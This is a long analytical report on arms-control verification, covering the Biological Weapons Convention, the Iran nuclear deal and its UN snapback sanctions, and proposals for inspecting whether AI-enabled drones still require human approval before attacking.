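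Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years in disputes over access. Western experts never entered the main Russian military biological institutes. The Convention's parties imposed no penalty, partly because Western governments wanted the new Russian government to succeed and it had promised to dismantle what its predecessor had built.

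Pasechnik defected about sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded, by which time the programme had weapons ready to produce. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq, too, concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled over a family dispute. His defection was a matter of chance, and states cannot count on timely detection if it depends on someone defecting.

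### How the verification protocol failed

The Convention's parties began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The final draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and admit investigators after an accusation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and declined to negotiate further on it. Talks stopped soon afterwards, and the Convention still has no standing verification system.

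Wasil and colleagues attribute the American refusal to concern about proprietary information. A drug company's most valuable secrets may include the microbe strain it grows and the growing conditions, and an inspector looking for weapons work would examine both. Daley also cites disputes over biodefence and export controls. Laboratories that develop defences against biological attack handle the same agents an attacker would use, so inspectors could learn which attacks a country was least ready for. Some developing countries also wanted wealthier states to loosen their restrictions on selling biological equipment, but the wealthier states saw these restrictions as a second line of defence against cheating.

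The United States also argued that the protocol would not catch a determined violator. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector might find nothing suspicious in a plant that could switch to weapons production after the visit. Supporters replied that inspections would at least complicate cheating and force a violator to maintain a convincing cover story. Neither side had much proof, since nobody had tried such a system on a large biotechnology industry.

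### Why missiles were easier to inspect than microbes

Vaynman and Volpe explain such differences through two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It is low if the military and civilian versions look alike, come from the same production process, appear in the same kinds of place, or can be converted quickly. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspections of a widely used technology are riskier for the inspected state, because inspectors are likely to see other weapons or trade secrets nearby.

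If a technology is hard to distinguish, the parties to an agreement need close inspection to detect cheating. If it is also highly integrated, they are unwilling to permit it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They test the idea on 24 technologies, dividing some by period for a total of 29 episodes.

| | Easy to tell from civilian use | Hard to tell from civilian use |
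|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: several agreements | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Cruise missiles and warships: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

Anti-satellite weapons illustrate the dead zone. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they could reveal too much about American military and civilian space activity. The "is capable of" wording in the Geneva definition of autonomous weapons raises a similar difficulty.

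A proposed freeze on long-range rockets failed in 1964, but limits succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets, as the Soviet Union moved its missiles into silos and built separate, larger rockets for space. They cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that identified the two kinds by their design and launch sites. Both changes happened in the same years and each would have helped, so it is hard to isolate one cause.

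Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 episodes, moderate support in one, and nothing that contradicts it. Because they defined the categories and assigned the scores themselves, these results deserve some caution. Their treatment of chemical and biological technology is especially hard to reconcile. They rate both as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones, yet they place modern biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology in the more hopeful category of technologies with few uses. According to Wasil and colleagues, Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors can arrive on 12 hours' notice at a site that another state has challenged. The two properties alone therefore cannot explain why the ban on chemical weapons has inspectors and the ban on biological weapons does not.

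They also explain less about the 9M729. Vaynman and Volpe rate cruise missiles as easy to distinguish because nobody confuses one with a civilian product. But the dispute over the 9M729 was about whether the weapon was banned. That depended on its range, which an observer could not determine by looking at a parked missile.

### How verification has varied across treaties

Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University compared 31 agreements during a two-day research event in April 2026. Their paper, *Trust but Quantify*, scores each agreement from 0 to 100 on how demanding its verification is. The score depends on factors such as how many verification methods a treaty provides, how much access inspectors get, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. The INF Treaty scored 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. START I, which limited long-range nuclear weapons,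 scored highest, at 59.

Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on verification, on average, than other treaties. There were large exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which scored far lower than the danger of biological weapons would suggest. Wan and colleagues think politics explains such exceptions better than the weapons themselves do. Most of the highest-scoring agreements were between Washington and Moscow, each of which had the incentive and the power to demand rigorous checks from the other. Agreements among many states tended to have weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons.

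The researchers chose the weight of each component themselves, so the exact scores mean little, but the gap between the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention is too wide to depend much on those choices. A high score also reflects a treaty's provisions rather than their effect at a given time. The INF Treaty earned its 54 points for inspections that had ended seven years before the 9M729 tests allegedly began in 2008.

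In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a second Uppsala team, Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorted 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 by their form of oversight. Nearly 40% had none. The team counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which, New START, expired in February 2026. The categories are loose. The team groups the SALT agreements of the 1970s with treaties that allowed inspections, while Coe and Vaynman class SALT I as a deal that needed no inspections. Still, the decline after the 1990s is so steep that reclassifying a few treaties would probably not remove it.

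The team compares autonomous weapons to biological ones and warns that an agreement on military AI could end up relying on voluntary reports that nobody checks. It suggests copying the process that produced the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, in which willing states set a deadline and allowed votes so that no single government could block a text. This process might produce a treaty on autonomous weapons sooner than the Geneva talks, but the parties would still need a way to inspect one another's drones. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty.

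### What AI-enabled weapons share with missiles and microbes

Inspectors can count drones and examine them one at a time, as they could with INF missiles. But in both cases, the difference between a permitted weapon and a banned one may not be visible. Under the hypothetical agreement between States A and B, State B could use the method that the United States attributed to Russia. It could openly test drones that attack empty vehicles without approval, which the agreement allows, and also test drones that recognise people and then wait for an operator's approval. Combining the results would give it a drone that attacks people without approval, and State A would never have observed a forbidden test.

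Secret development looks more like the Soviet biological programme. A team training a targeting model could work inside a company that sells rescue drones, just as Biopreparat's scientists worked behind vaccine research. Formally ending the work would not erase the knowledge, since engineers who have built an unconstrained system once can build it again. But the Soviet programme needed factories, test ranges and tens of thousands of workers, whereas changing a drone's control program might take a handful of programmers. Fewer people would know about the violation, so State A would have fewer possible defectors to learn from, although one of them could carry out the entire control program on a memory card.

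AI-enabled weapons may be harder to inspect than either precedent. Vaynman and Volpe rate biological weapons as having few military uses, so an inspector of a weapons laboratory could learn only a limited amount about the rest of the armed forces. They expect AI to spread through almost every military activity, so access to its code would expose much more. Their forecast for AI goes beyond their data, which exclude technologies that only improve or form part of other weapons. Where a technology is this hard to inspect, they recommend that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, though they accept that states would then be responding after the damage.

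Large models used to direct a campaign are a partial exception. Daley, who writes about the most advanced AI in general, places the computing clusters that train such models between silo-based missiles and biotechnology. Inspectors could find a cluster, but they would still have to establish what its chips were doing, because the same chips may serve a commercial product one week and an intelligence agency the next.

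## The Iran nuclear deal: time to a weapon and the automatic return of sanctions

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided both inspectors and a penalty for cheating, whereas the INF Treaty prescribed no penalty and the Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors. The Iran deal's negotiators designed both around an estimate of how long Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb. Iran concluded the deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA checked its compliance.

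### How the limits added up to about a year

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. The rest is almost all uranium-238. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235, and bomb makers want about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which push the heavier uranium-238 outward, and passing the slightly richer gas to the next machine.

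The deal limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years, according to Middle East Eye's *The Iran nuclear agreement in a nutshell*. For 15 years Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67%. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, explains that during those 15 years Iran could enrich uranium only at its Natanz plant and not at Fordow, which lies inside a mountain. To meet these limits, Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and gave up 98% of its uranium stockpile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

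A short formula connects the limits to the time Iran would have needed:

*t* = (*W* − *s*) / (*n* × *c*)

Here *W* is the enrichment work needed for one bomb starting from natural uranium, *s* is the work the existing stockpile saves, *n* is the number of centrifuges, and *c* is the work each centrifuge does in a year.

The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. Producing that much in uranium enriched to 90% takes about 5,400 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. An IR-1 centrifuge provides about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them provide about 4,550. Starting with the full permitted stockpile would have saved Iran about 900 units, leaving 4,500, or just under a year's work. These figures are approximate because they depend on how well the centrifuges run and how much uranium-235 the operators leave in the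 waste.

| Starting material | Work left for one bomb | Time with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | About 5,400 units | 14 months |
| Natural uranium plus 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | About 4,500 units | 12 months |
| Enough uranium at 60% | About 100 units | About a week |

The time falls so sharply at 60% because most of the effort goes into the early stages. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Enriching to 3.67% removes about 800 of the other atoms, and by 60% only about five of those others remain. Reaching 90% means removing four more. A cap on centrifuges alone would therefore have done little to lengthen the time to a weapon if Iran had been free to stockpile uranium at 60%.

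The Obama administration estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's time to a weapon from two to three months to at least a year. The deal's text contains no such figure, and Iran denies seeking a bomb, but Iranian engineers could check the calculation as easily as American ones.

The one-year estimate covered only the time needed to produce the uranium for a weapon, and Iran would have needed further months to build a working warhead. The estimate also assumed that Iran would use plants the inspectors knew about. To guard against a secret plant, the deal let inspectors follow uranium from the mines onward and monitor the manufacture of centrifuge parts. To run a secret plant, Iran would therefore have had to hide a supply of uranium and centrifuges as well as the building.

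### What other governments could do in a year

The limits lengthened *b*, the time State B needs to gain an advantage in the earlier example, so that discovery and response (*d* + *r*) could finish first. The IAEA would probably have discovered a breach at Natanz quickly, because it had cameras and seals there and inspectors visited regularly. If inspectors asked to see an undeclared site and Iran objected, the deal gave the parties up to 24 days to settle the matter.

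Any party could refer a breach to a joint commission, according to a summary by the Iranian American advocacy group NIAC. That procedure could take about 35 days, and the Security Council then had 30 more. If these periods followed the 24 days allowed for resolving a dispute over inspectors' access, about 89 days would pass before sanctions returned. If Iran needed only two to three months to produce enough uranium for a weapon, it could have finished by then. If it needed a year, other governments would still have had about nine months to bargain, wait for the sanctions to hurt, or prepare a military attack.

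This margin was temporary. From the eighth year Iran could begin building and stockpiling more advanced centrifuges, which the Bipartisan Policy Center warned would give it a "surge capacity" once the first limits ended. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* calculates that the larger capacity Iran could later build would be enough to make fuel for almost 50 weapons a year. Critics considered this a fatal flaw. Supporters answered that Iran had been months from a bomb's worth of uranium without any deal, and that a decade's delay was worth having.

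### The sanctions clause in Resolution 2231

Between 2006 and 2010, the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, most of them imposing sanctions. Its *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal, ended all six once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps the deal required. It also included a way to restore them, which diplomats call "snapback".

Any state taking part in the deal could start the process, without a finding from the IAEA or a court, by notifying the Council of an issue it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submitted one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the Council adopted the draft, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day. The complaining state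 could stop the process by reporting that Iran had resolved the issue.

The wording of that draft reversed the effect of the veto. The Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes to impose sanctions, and any of the five permanent members can block them, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Under the clause, the Council voted instead on whether to continue the relief. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the draft, and a Russian or Chinese veto could not prevent this. Russia and China accepted this arrangement when they voted for the resolution in July 2015.

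The resolution exempted contracts that companies had signed in good faith before sanctions returned. It also noted Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. The clause for automatically restoring sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption. Paragraph 27 stated that the deal set no precedent for other states or for principles of international law.

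The process for restoring sanctions was automatic only after a government decided to complain, and a government could have many reasons to wait.

### From the American withdrawal to the strikes of June 2025

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, which also frightened many foreign companies away from Iran. Iran kept to its limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded both the stockpile and the enrichment limits, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021.

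Inspectors knew of these steps almost at once, and Iran announced most of them itself. Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, according to a United Nations (2025) report, but did not take the complaint to the Security Council for another five years. They still hoped to save the deal, and sanctions would probably have ended it.

The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 gave it a "fixed right" to do so even though it had left the deal. Most Security Council members replied that the United States was no longer a participant because it had left, and the UN did not restore its sanctions.

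In 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA could still visit Iran's declared nuclear sites, and by June 2025 it calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

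On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the 12-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew were operating. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started. The agency still doesn't know exactly where that plant is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

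### Restoring the sanctions, and the dispute over them

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause would expire. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its enriched uranium. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but this did not satisfy the three governments.

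On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the relief, and only four members supported it. Russia and China later tried to gain more time but failed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran then declared the Cairo arrangement void. Under the Council's ordinary rules, Russia and China could have vetoed the sanctions, but the clause meant they needed nine votes to continue the relief.

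They have since disputed that the clause took effect. In March 2026, Russia argued that the European governments and the United States had lost the right to use it by violating the deal themselves, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Another objection, made in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated in the summer of 2025, was that a complaint had to begin with the deal's own dispute process. The three European governments said they had already met that condition by opening the process in 2020.

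The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as back in force. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals with Iran and penalise work on ballistic missiles (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). Their return also revived a Security Council committee to oversee them and authorised a panel of experts to investigate violations. Russia and China blocked the appointment of a committee chair, and the Council never approved the panel's members. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which 11 of the Council's 15 members supported.

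The United States now plans a monitoring body outside the Council, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports a claim by the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, that Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. The expert panel would have been the natural body to investigate that claim.

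The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. An interim deal in June left the nuclear programme to two months of further talks, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026), but Iran's foreign minister says fighting resumed 15 days later. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports in *هيئة بحرية بريطانية*.

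By early December neither the United States nor Iran seemed close to a settlement. On 1 December Trump told reporters that the United States was not seeking an agreement in any form (the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Трамп*, 2026). The next day Iran wrote to the UN that Resolution 2231 and everything under it had ended in October 2025 (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026).

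### What the automatic penalty achieved

The clause achieved its drafters' main aim by restoring sanctions over the opposition of two permanent members of the Security Council, which a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention could not have done. The prospect of sanctions may also have helped persuade Iran to accept the Cairo arrangement.

But the reversed veto applied only to the sanctions. Russia and China could still block the further decisions needed to fill the committee's posts and renew the expert panel. They could also keep trading with Iran on the grounds that no UN sanctions existed. A better clause might have named the experts in advance and given them a mandate that lasted as long as the sanctions, though it could not have forced a great power to cooperate.

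The clause has a mixed record as a deterrent. Iran kept to the limits while it was receiving the promised relief, and broke them one at a time after the United States had withdrawn much of that relief. No one can know whether the threat of UN sanctions would have held Iran back if the United States had stayed. The size of the penalty was probably also a weakness. The clause restored all the UN sanctions or none, so a government that used it over a small breach would have had no larger UN penalty left for a big one. Iran had also said it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds for leaving the deal.

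The sanctions did not bring the inspectors back either. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. They had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors now cannot verify the location of the 440.9 kg or of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium.

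Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Its complaint illustrates the transparency-security tradeoff. Iran has an obvious interest in making the accusation, but a state in its position could reasonably worry that attackers would use an inspector's report on surviving uranium to choose targets.

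### What has no equivalent for AI-enabled weapons

The Iran deal depended on a material that inspectors could weigh. Even now, a hidden stock of uranium has to be somewhere, and inspectors who regained access could measure it and compare it with their last figure. If State B kept an unconstrained system for its drones, inspectors would have no quantity to compare, and State B could not prove that it had deleted the last copy. Inspectors could count chips, but the easier ways around the constraint need very few of them.

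States A and B would also have no agreed way to calculate the time to a breach. For uranium, physics fixes the amount of separation work needed, and inspectors can count the centrifuges and measure the stock. But the work needed to build a targeting model depends on the skill of the engineers, the data they have and the models they can download. It can fall overnight when someone publishes a better open-weight model. Any estimate would have to be based on State B's quickest route to a breach, which is to delete the approval step rather than train a new system.

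A 30-day countdown to renewed sanctions would then start far too late to keep State B from benefiting. Sanctions could still punish State B, and the prospect of them might deter it, but they could not interrupt the project as they might have interrupted a year of enriching uranium.

The penalty would also be harder to arrange. Resolution 2231 revived measures that the Council had already passed against a country without a veto. There are no comparable sanctions on AI-enabled weapons to revive, and several of the states most able to build such weapons have vetoes. They would have to agree in advance to a penalty that others could impose on them.

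Iran was a year from a bomb's worth of uranium partly because it gave up most of its centrifuges and stockpile under the deal. Before that, it had been much closer. States A and B could try something similar by designing drones so that removing the approval step is slow and difficult. Inspectors would then need a way to confirm that the step was still there.

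## Proposals for checking the weapon itself

Inspectors checking State B's drones would have to establish that each one still waits for an operator before attacking a person. They could weigh Iran's uranium, but nothing on the outside of a drone shows whether it waits for an operator. A drone under remote control already carries a camera, a radio, a processor and a warhead. It may also have software that finds possible targets, ranks them and follows the chosen one, so that the operator only has to give the order. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) observed that making such a weapon fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

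In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. According to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), the head of Turkey's defence industry denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 this way but acknowledged that Turkish drones could do it. Inspecting a Kargu-2 would not settle the dispute, because the same hardware is consistent with both accounts.

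Reading the software would help only briefly, since State B could change it once the inspectors left. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject such inspections as far too intrusive, and considers it practically impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself.

### Limits on features that inspectors can see

States could avoid the software problem by regulating features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as a weapon's size, weight, endurance and payload. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of swarms of small drones that hunt people. States could ban all small armed drones, rather than only those with advanced software, and let each party use any software on its remaining weapons.

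None of State B's three routes would get around such a ban, because it would apply whatever software the drone runs. State B would have to hide the drones themselves. Inspectors would look for bomb bays, attachment points under the wings, and guns. Altmann would prefer to ban every armed vehicle without a crew, because that would be easier to verify, but he thinks the chance has passed. About 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. Kallenborn adds that Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones.

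Visible features also reveal less about small drones than about large ones. A civilian drone that carries parcels can carry a grenade instead, so State B could keep thousands of unarmed drones in a warehouse and arm them when the war began.

Lamberth and Scharre also consider rules about behaviour that other states can observe without seeing the algorithm, such as how armed autonomous ships should act near other vessels. They accept that a software update could quickly change this behaviour. State A would also face the problem that drones that wait for approval in every peacetime exercise may act differently once a war starts.

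### Sealed records of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose a treaty requiring a human decision each time a remotely operated weapon uses force, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming missiles and shells. Their scheme would let inspectors from an international organisation find out after an attack whether a human had ordered it.

Suppose one of State B's operators attacks a group of soldiers with a drone. The weapon will not work unless the operator and the responsible commander each have a physical key containing a code that identifies them. A "black box" at the control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. Another on the drone records the launch or shot and its time. State B keeps both recordings.

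A program then computes a hash of each recording, a short code derived from the entire file. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a standard hash function turning the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text.

The control station and the drone each have a "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are open to everyone. The boxes store the hashes with the time of each event. Right after the attack, the station sends its code to the drone over the radio link, and the drone's glass box stores that code too. The stored code shows that the drone was in contact with that particular station.

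Inspectors visit periodically to download the hashes and check that the glass boxes work. They learn nothing about State B's tactics, because the hashes are meaningless without the recordings. If State A later alleges that the soldiers died without an operator's approval, the organisation asks State B for the recordings, computes their hashes again and compares them with the stored ones. A mismatch would mean someone had altered the recordings. If the hashes match, inspectors can watch the operator choose the target and confirm that the command came before the shot.

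Altmann expects the organisation to wait months, but probably not much more than a year, so that the recordings no longer help an enemy. It could also select attacks at random. He thinks the cost would be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks and would need to add only the hashing software, the glass boxes and a way to read them.

### How State B could defeat the records

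The scheme works best against an edited control program. If State B deleted the approval step, its drones would attack without a command from any station, and State B could not forge a command later because no matching hash would exist from the time of the attack. Inspectors could also detect a swapped model if the drone's recording includes its camera images. For example, they might see people where the model reported a vehicle.

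The recordings would even help counter the excuse that an operator had approved all the targets as a group, because they would show whether a single command was followed by an hour of attacks. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that a treaty could require the operator to take one unmistakable action to select a target, at least where there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack.

State B's undeclared drones would have no glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, so an unregistered armed drone would itself be a violation. But State A would first have to find one.

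A hash can prove that nobody has changed a recording, but not that the recording shows what really happened. State B could film an operator pressing a button that has no effect on the drone. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, and Altmann wants researchers to systematically study methods of cheating. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises a similar doubt about recordings that a military stores centrally, because outsiders cannot be sure the data came from the weapon in question.

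Jamming would leave gaps in even honest operators' records. An operator might approve an attack seconds before the link fails, and the station's code would then never reach the drone. Many attack drones also destroy themselves on impact. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before they strike, but jamming could block that transmission too. In the heavily jammed war that State B expects, both sides would therefore have incomplete records, which would make State B's violations harder to identify.

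The records' greatest weakness is that they do not provide timely detection. State A would learn of the violation only after the attack, and possibly after losing the war. The records could still deter a government that fears later punishment or disgrace. Altmann lists as an unknown whether states would hand over the recordings, and State B would be hard to compel if it had won.

In a later post, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that the records, combined with routine inspections and national intelligence, would be a sufficient deterrent. They expect intelligence services to notice any forbidden activity large enough to matter strategically. This expectation relies on their original paper's claim that a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing, which a state would struggle to hide. The claim is more convincing for a new kind of swarm than for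 the drones State B has declared, which it can test openly against empty vehicles.

### What would make an attack suspicious

State A would need some reason to ask for the recordings of a particular attack. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, or for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control. Kallenborn proposes similar signs but cautions that hundreds of drones can also fly preprogrammed routes, and few people want to ban that. Drones that change course together in response to events would be better evidence.

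Investigators may recover flight logs, images and video from a drone's wreckage, and trace its parts. Kallenborn would treat the lack of any means of receiving commands as strong evidence that the drone had acted autonomously, and the lack of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that it could not have. Mittelsteadt is more careful about inferring anything from a missing chip, because ordinary processors may be good enough to run AI on small drones. His caution seems justified for a model that only has to recognise people and trucks.

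Military drones may also encrypt their data or self-destruct to keep investigators out. Even intact hardware would prove little in State B's case, because its declared drones are supposed to have both a radio receiver and software that recognises targets. Investigators would have to recover the control program and the model.

### Opening only part of the drone

Mittelsteadt, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that inspectors examine only some of a drone's subsystems. Many experts assume that inspectors would need to read all of its software, since an AI program that controls the weapon could be hidden in any part they skipped. A drone consists of subsystems for navigation, communication, fuel, weapon release and so on, and under his proposal its owner would keep most of them closed. Inspectors would assume that AI controls everything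 in these "quarantine zones" and examine only the "verification zones", the subsystems that matter for the agreement.

To check that a human orders each attack, inspectors would read the weapon-release software and trace where its commands come from. The drone would pass only if commands to fire could come solely from the operator, through subsystems that the inspectors had examined. The owner could prevent closed subsystems from sending such commands by leaving out the wires that would carry them. Another option is a "checkpoint", a short program through which all instructions to the weapon must pass. It might accept target coordinates from closed navigation software but reject an order to fire from it. Inspectors could then concentrate on the checkpoint, which should be simple enough to understand.

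The agreement between States A and B would undermine this design because it lets drones attack empty vehicles without approval. The weapon must therefore sometimes fire based on the recognition model's output, and the checkpoint cannot tell whether a target labeled a vehicle is really a person. State B's swapped model would get past the checkpoint. Requiring approval for every attack would be much easier to verify, but both states could no longer attack vehicles autonomously. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime states have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

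Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the subsystems of existing drones may be too interconnected to separate. Designers would have to build the zones into new models, and opening them to foreigners would create some risk of cyberattack.

He also suggests a quicker and less intrusive inspection that looks only for AI chips. Large drones that must react fast will probably need such chips, so finding none in the weapon-release subsystem would be informative. But the inspection would not help with State B, whose drones may legitimately run AI.

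### Detecting changes after the inspectors leave

Inspectors could also hash a drone's approved software and keep the hash. On the next visit they would compute it again, and any difference would show that someone had changed the software. Mittelsteadt imagines a device on the drone that does this regularly and broadcasts the result, which would shorten the gap between checks. If the hash covered both the control program and the model, it would expose the two easiest of State B's routes.

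The inspectors would have to trust whatever computes the hash. If the drone's own processor computed it, State B could program the processor to keep returning the approved hash. Even accurate hashes would cause false alarms, because militaries update their software often. Lamberth and Scharre warn that an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could lead other states to assume a violation. They suggest putting the approved code in memory that nobody can rewrite. To change the code, State B would then have to replace a part in each of 1,000 drones instead of sending them all a file, which would take longer and involve more people.

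Mittelsteadt's most unusual proposal relies on the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics emit as they run. A sensor fixed to the drone would learn the normal pattern and alert inspectors to unfamiliar ones, without reading any code. He cites research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that detected malicious software this way more than 99% of the time. He says a drone would be harder to monitor because its circuits age, jamming equipment and power lines interfere with the signal, and a model's emissions may vary with the data it processes.

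The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls the radiation method very speculative and doubts it would work against a state trying to deceive the inspectors. That seems fair, because the 99% result concerns malicious software that an intruder slips into a system. State B owns the drone and could spend months adjusting its altered program until the emissions looked normal.

### Checking development, pairing and activation

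The 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contains the most detailed review of options for checking AI-enabled weapons. It divides the life of such a weapon into three stages, which are developing a model, pairing it with a device, and activating the device in use. State B could have an acceptable model tested and then install a different one, so approval at one stage is of little use without a check at the next. The researchers examine four claims that a state might try to prove.

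**The AI cannot operate the weapon.** A neutral party would study the hardware design and inspect the drones to confirm that the AI cannot access functions such as firing. State B could rewire a drone later, although a whistleblower, another inspection or a captured drone might reveal it. State B could also have a distant computer, instead of a human, send the firing signal. But the drone would still need a radio link, and State B's reason for cheating is to let its drones attack without one.

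**The hardware is too weak for autonomy.** State B would show that a drone's processor, memory, internal connections or power supply cannot support full autonomy. This evidence would still hold if the software changed, but it becomes less reliable as engineers fit capable models onto weaker chips. The approach also conflicts with the agreement between States A and B, since a drone that attacks vehicles by itself needs enough computing power to recognise them.

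To verify that the installed model is the approved one, the parties would first test the model and then use its hash as a fingerprint. In the least speculative version, they would load the model onto the drone in a facility that both parties have checked. The drone would encrypt the model with a key unique to its own hardware, and inspectors would record the fingerprint of the encrypted version. They could test the drone again later, perhaps even as wreckage, without being able to copy the model. As far as the researchers know, nobody has built the necessary hardware or facilities, and they guess that several years of focused effort might be enough to build them.

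They also describe chips that run a model only if it has a valid licence, and chips that keep a permanent list of every model they have loaded. Such a list could reveal that State B had installed an unconstrained model for one night and restored the approved one before an inspection.

**The state has used the weapon as agreed.** A chip could enforce simple rules and shut down if the drone broke them, much as civilian satellite-navigation receivers must stop working at speeds or altitudes typical of missiles. The checks would use scarce computing power, and State B would possess the chip and could study how to evade them. Few armed forces would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle. The researchers consider recordings like Gubrud and Altmann's more practical because these need no speculative technology. State B could send the hashes in daily or weekly bundles to conceal how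 many drones it had deployed.

### A drone that accepts only one model

A more drastic version of the pairing check would prevent a drone from ever running a model other than the one inspectors saw installed, and prevent anyone from copying that model to another device. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative outlines a possible design based on a physical unclonable function, an object whose tiny irregularities serve as a secret key. Even slight damage to the object destroys the key.

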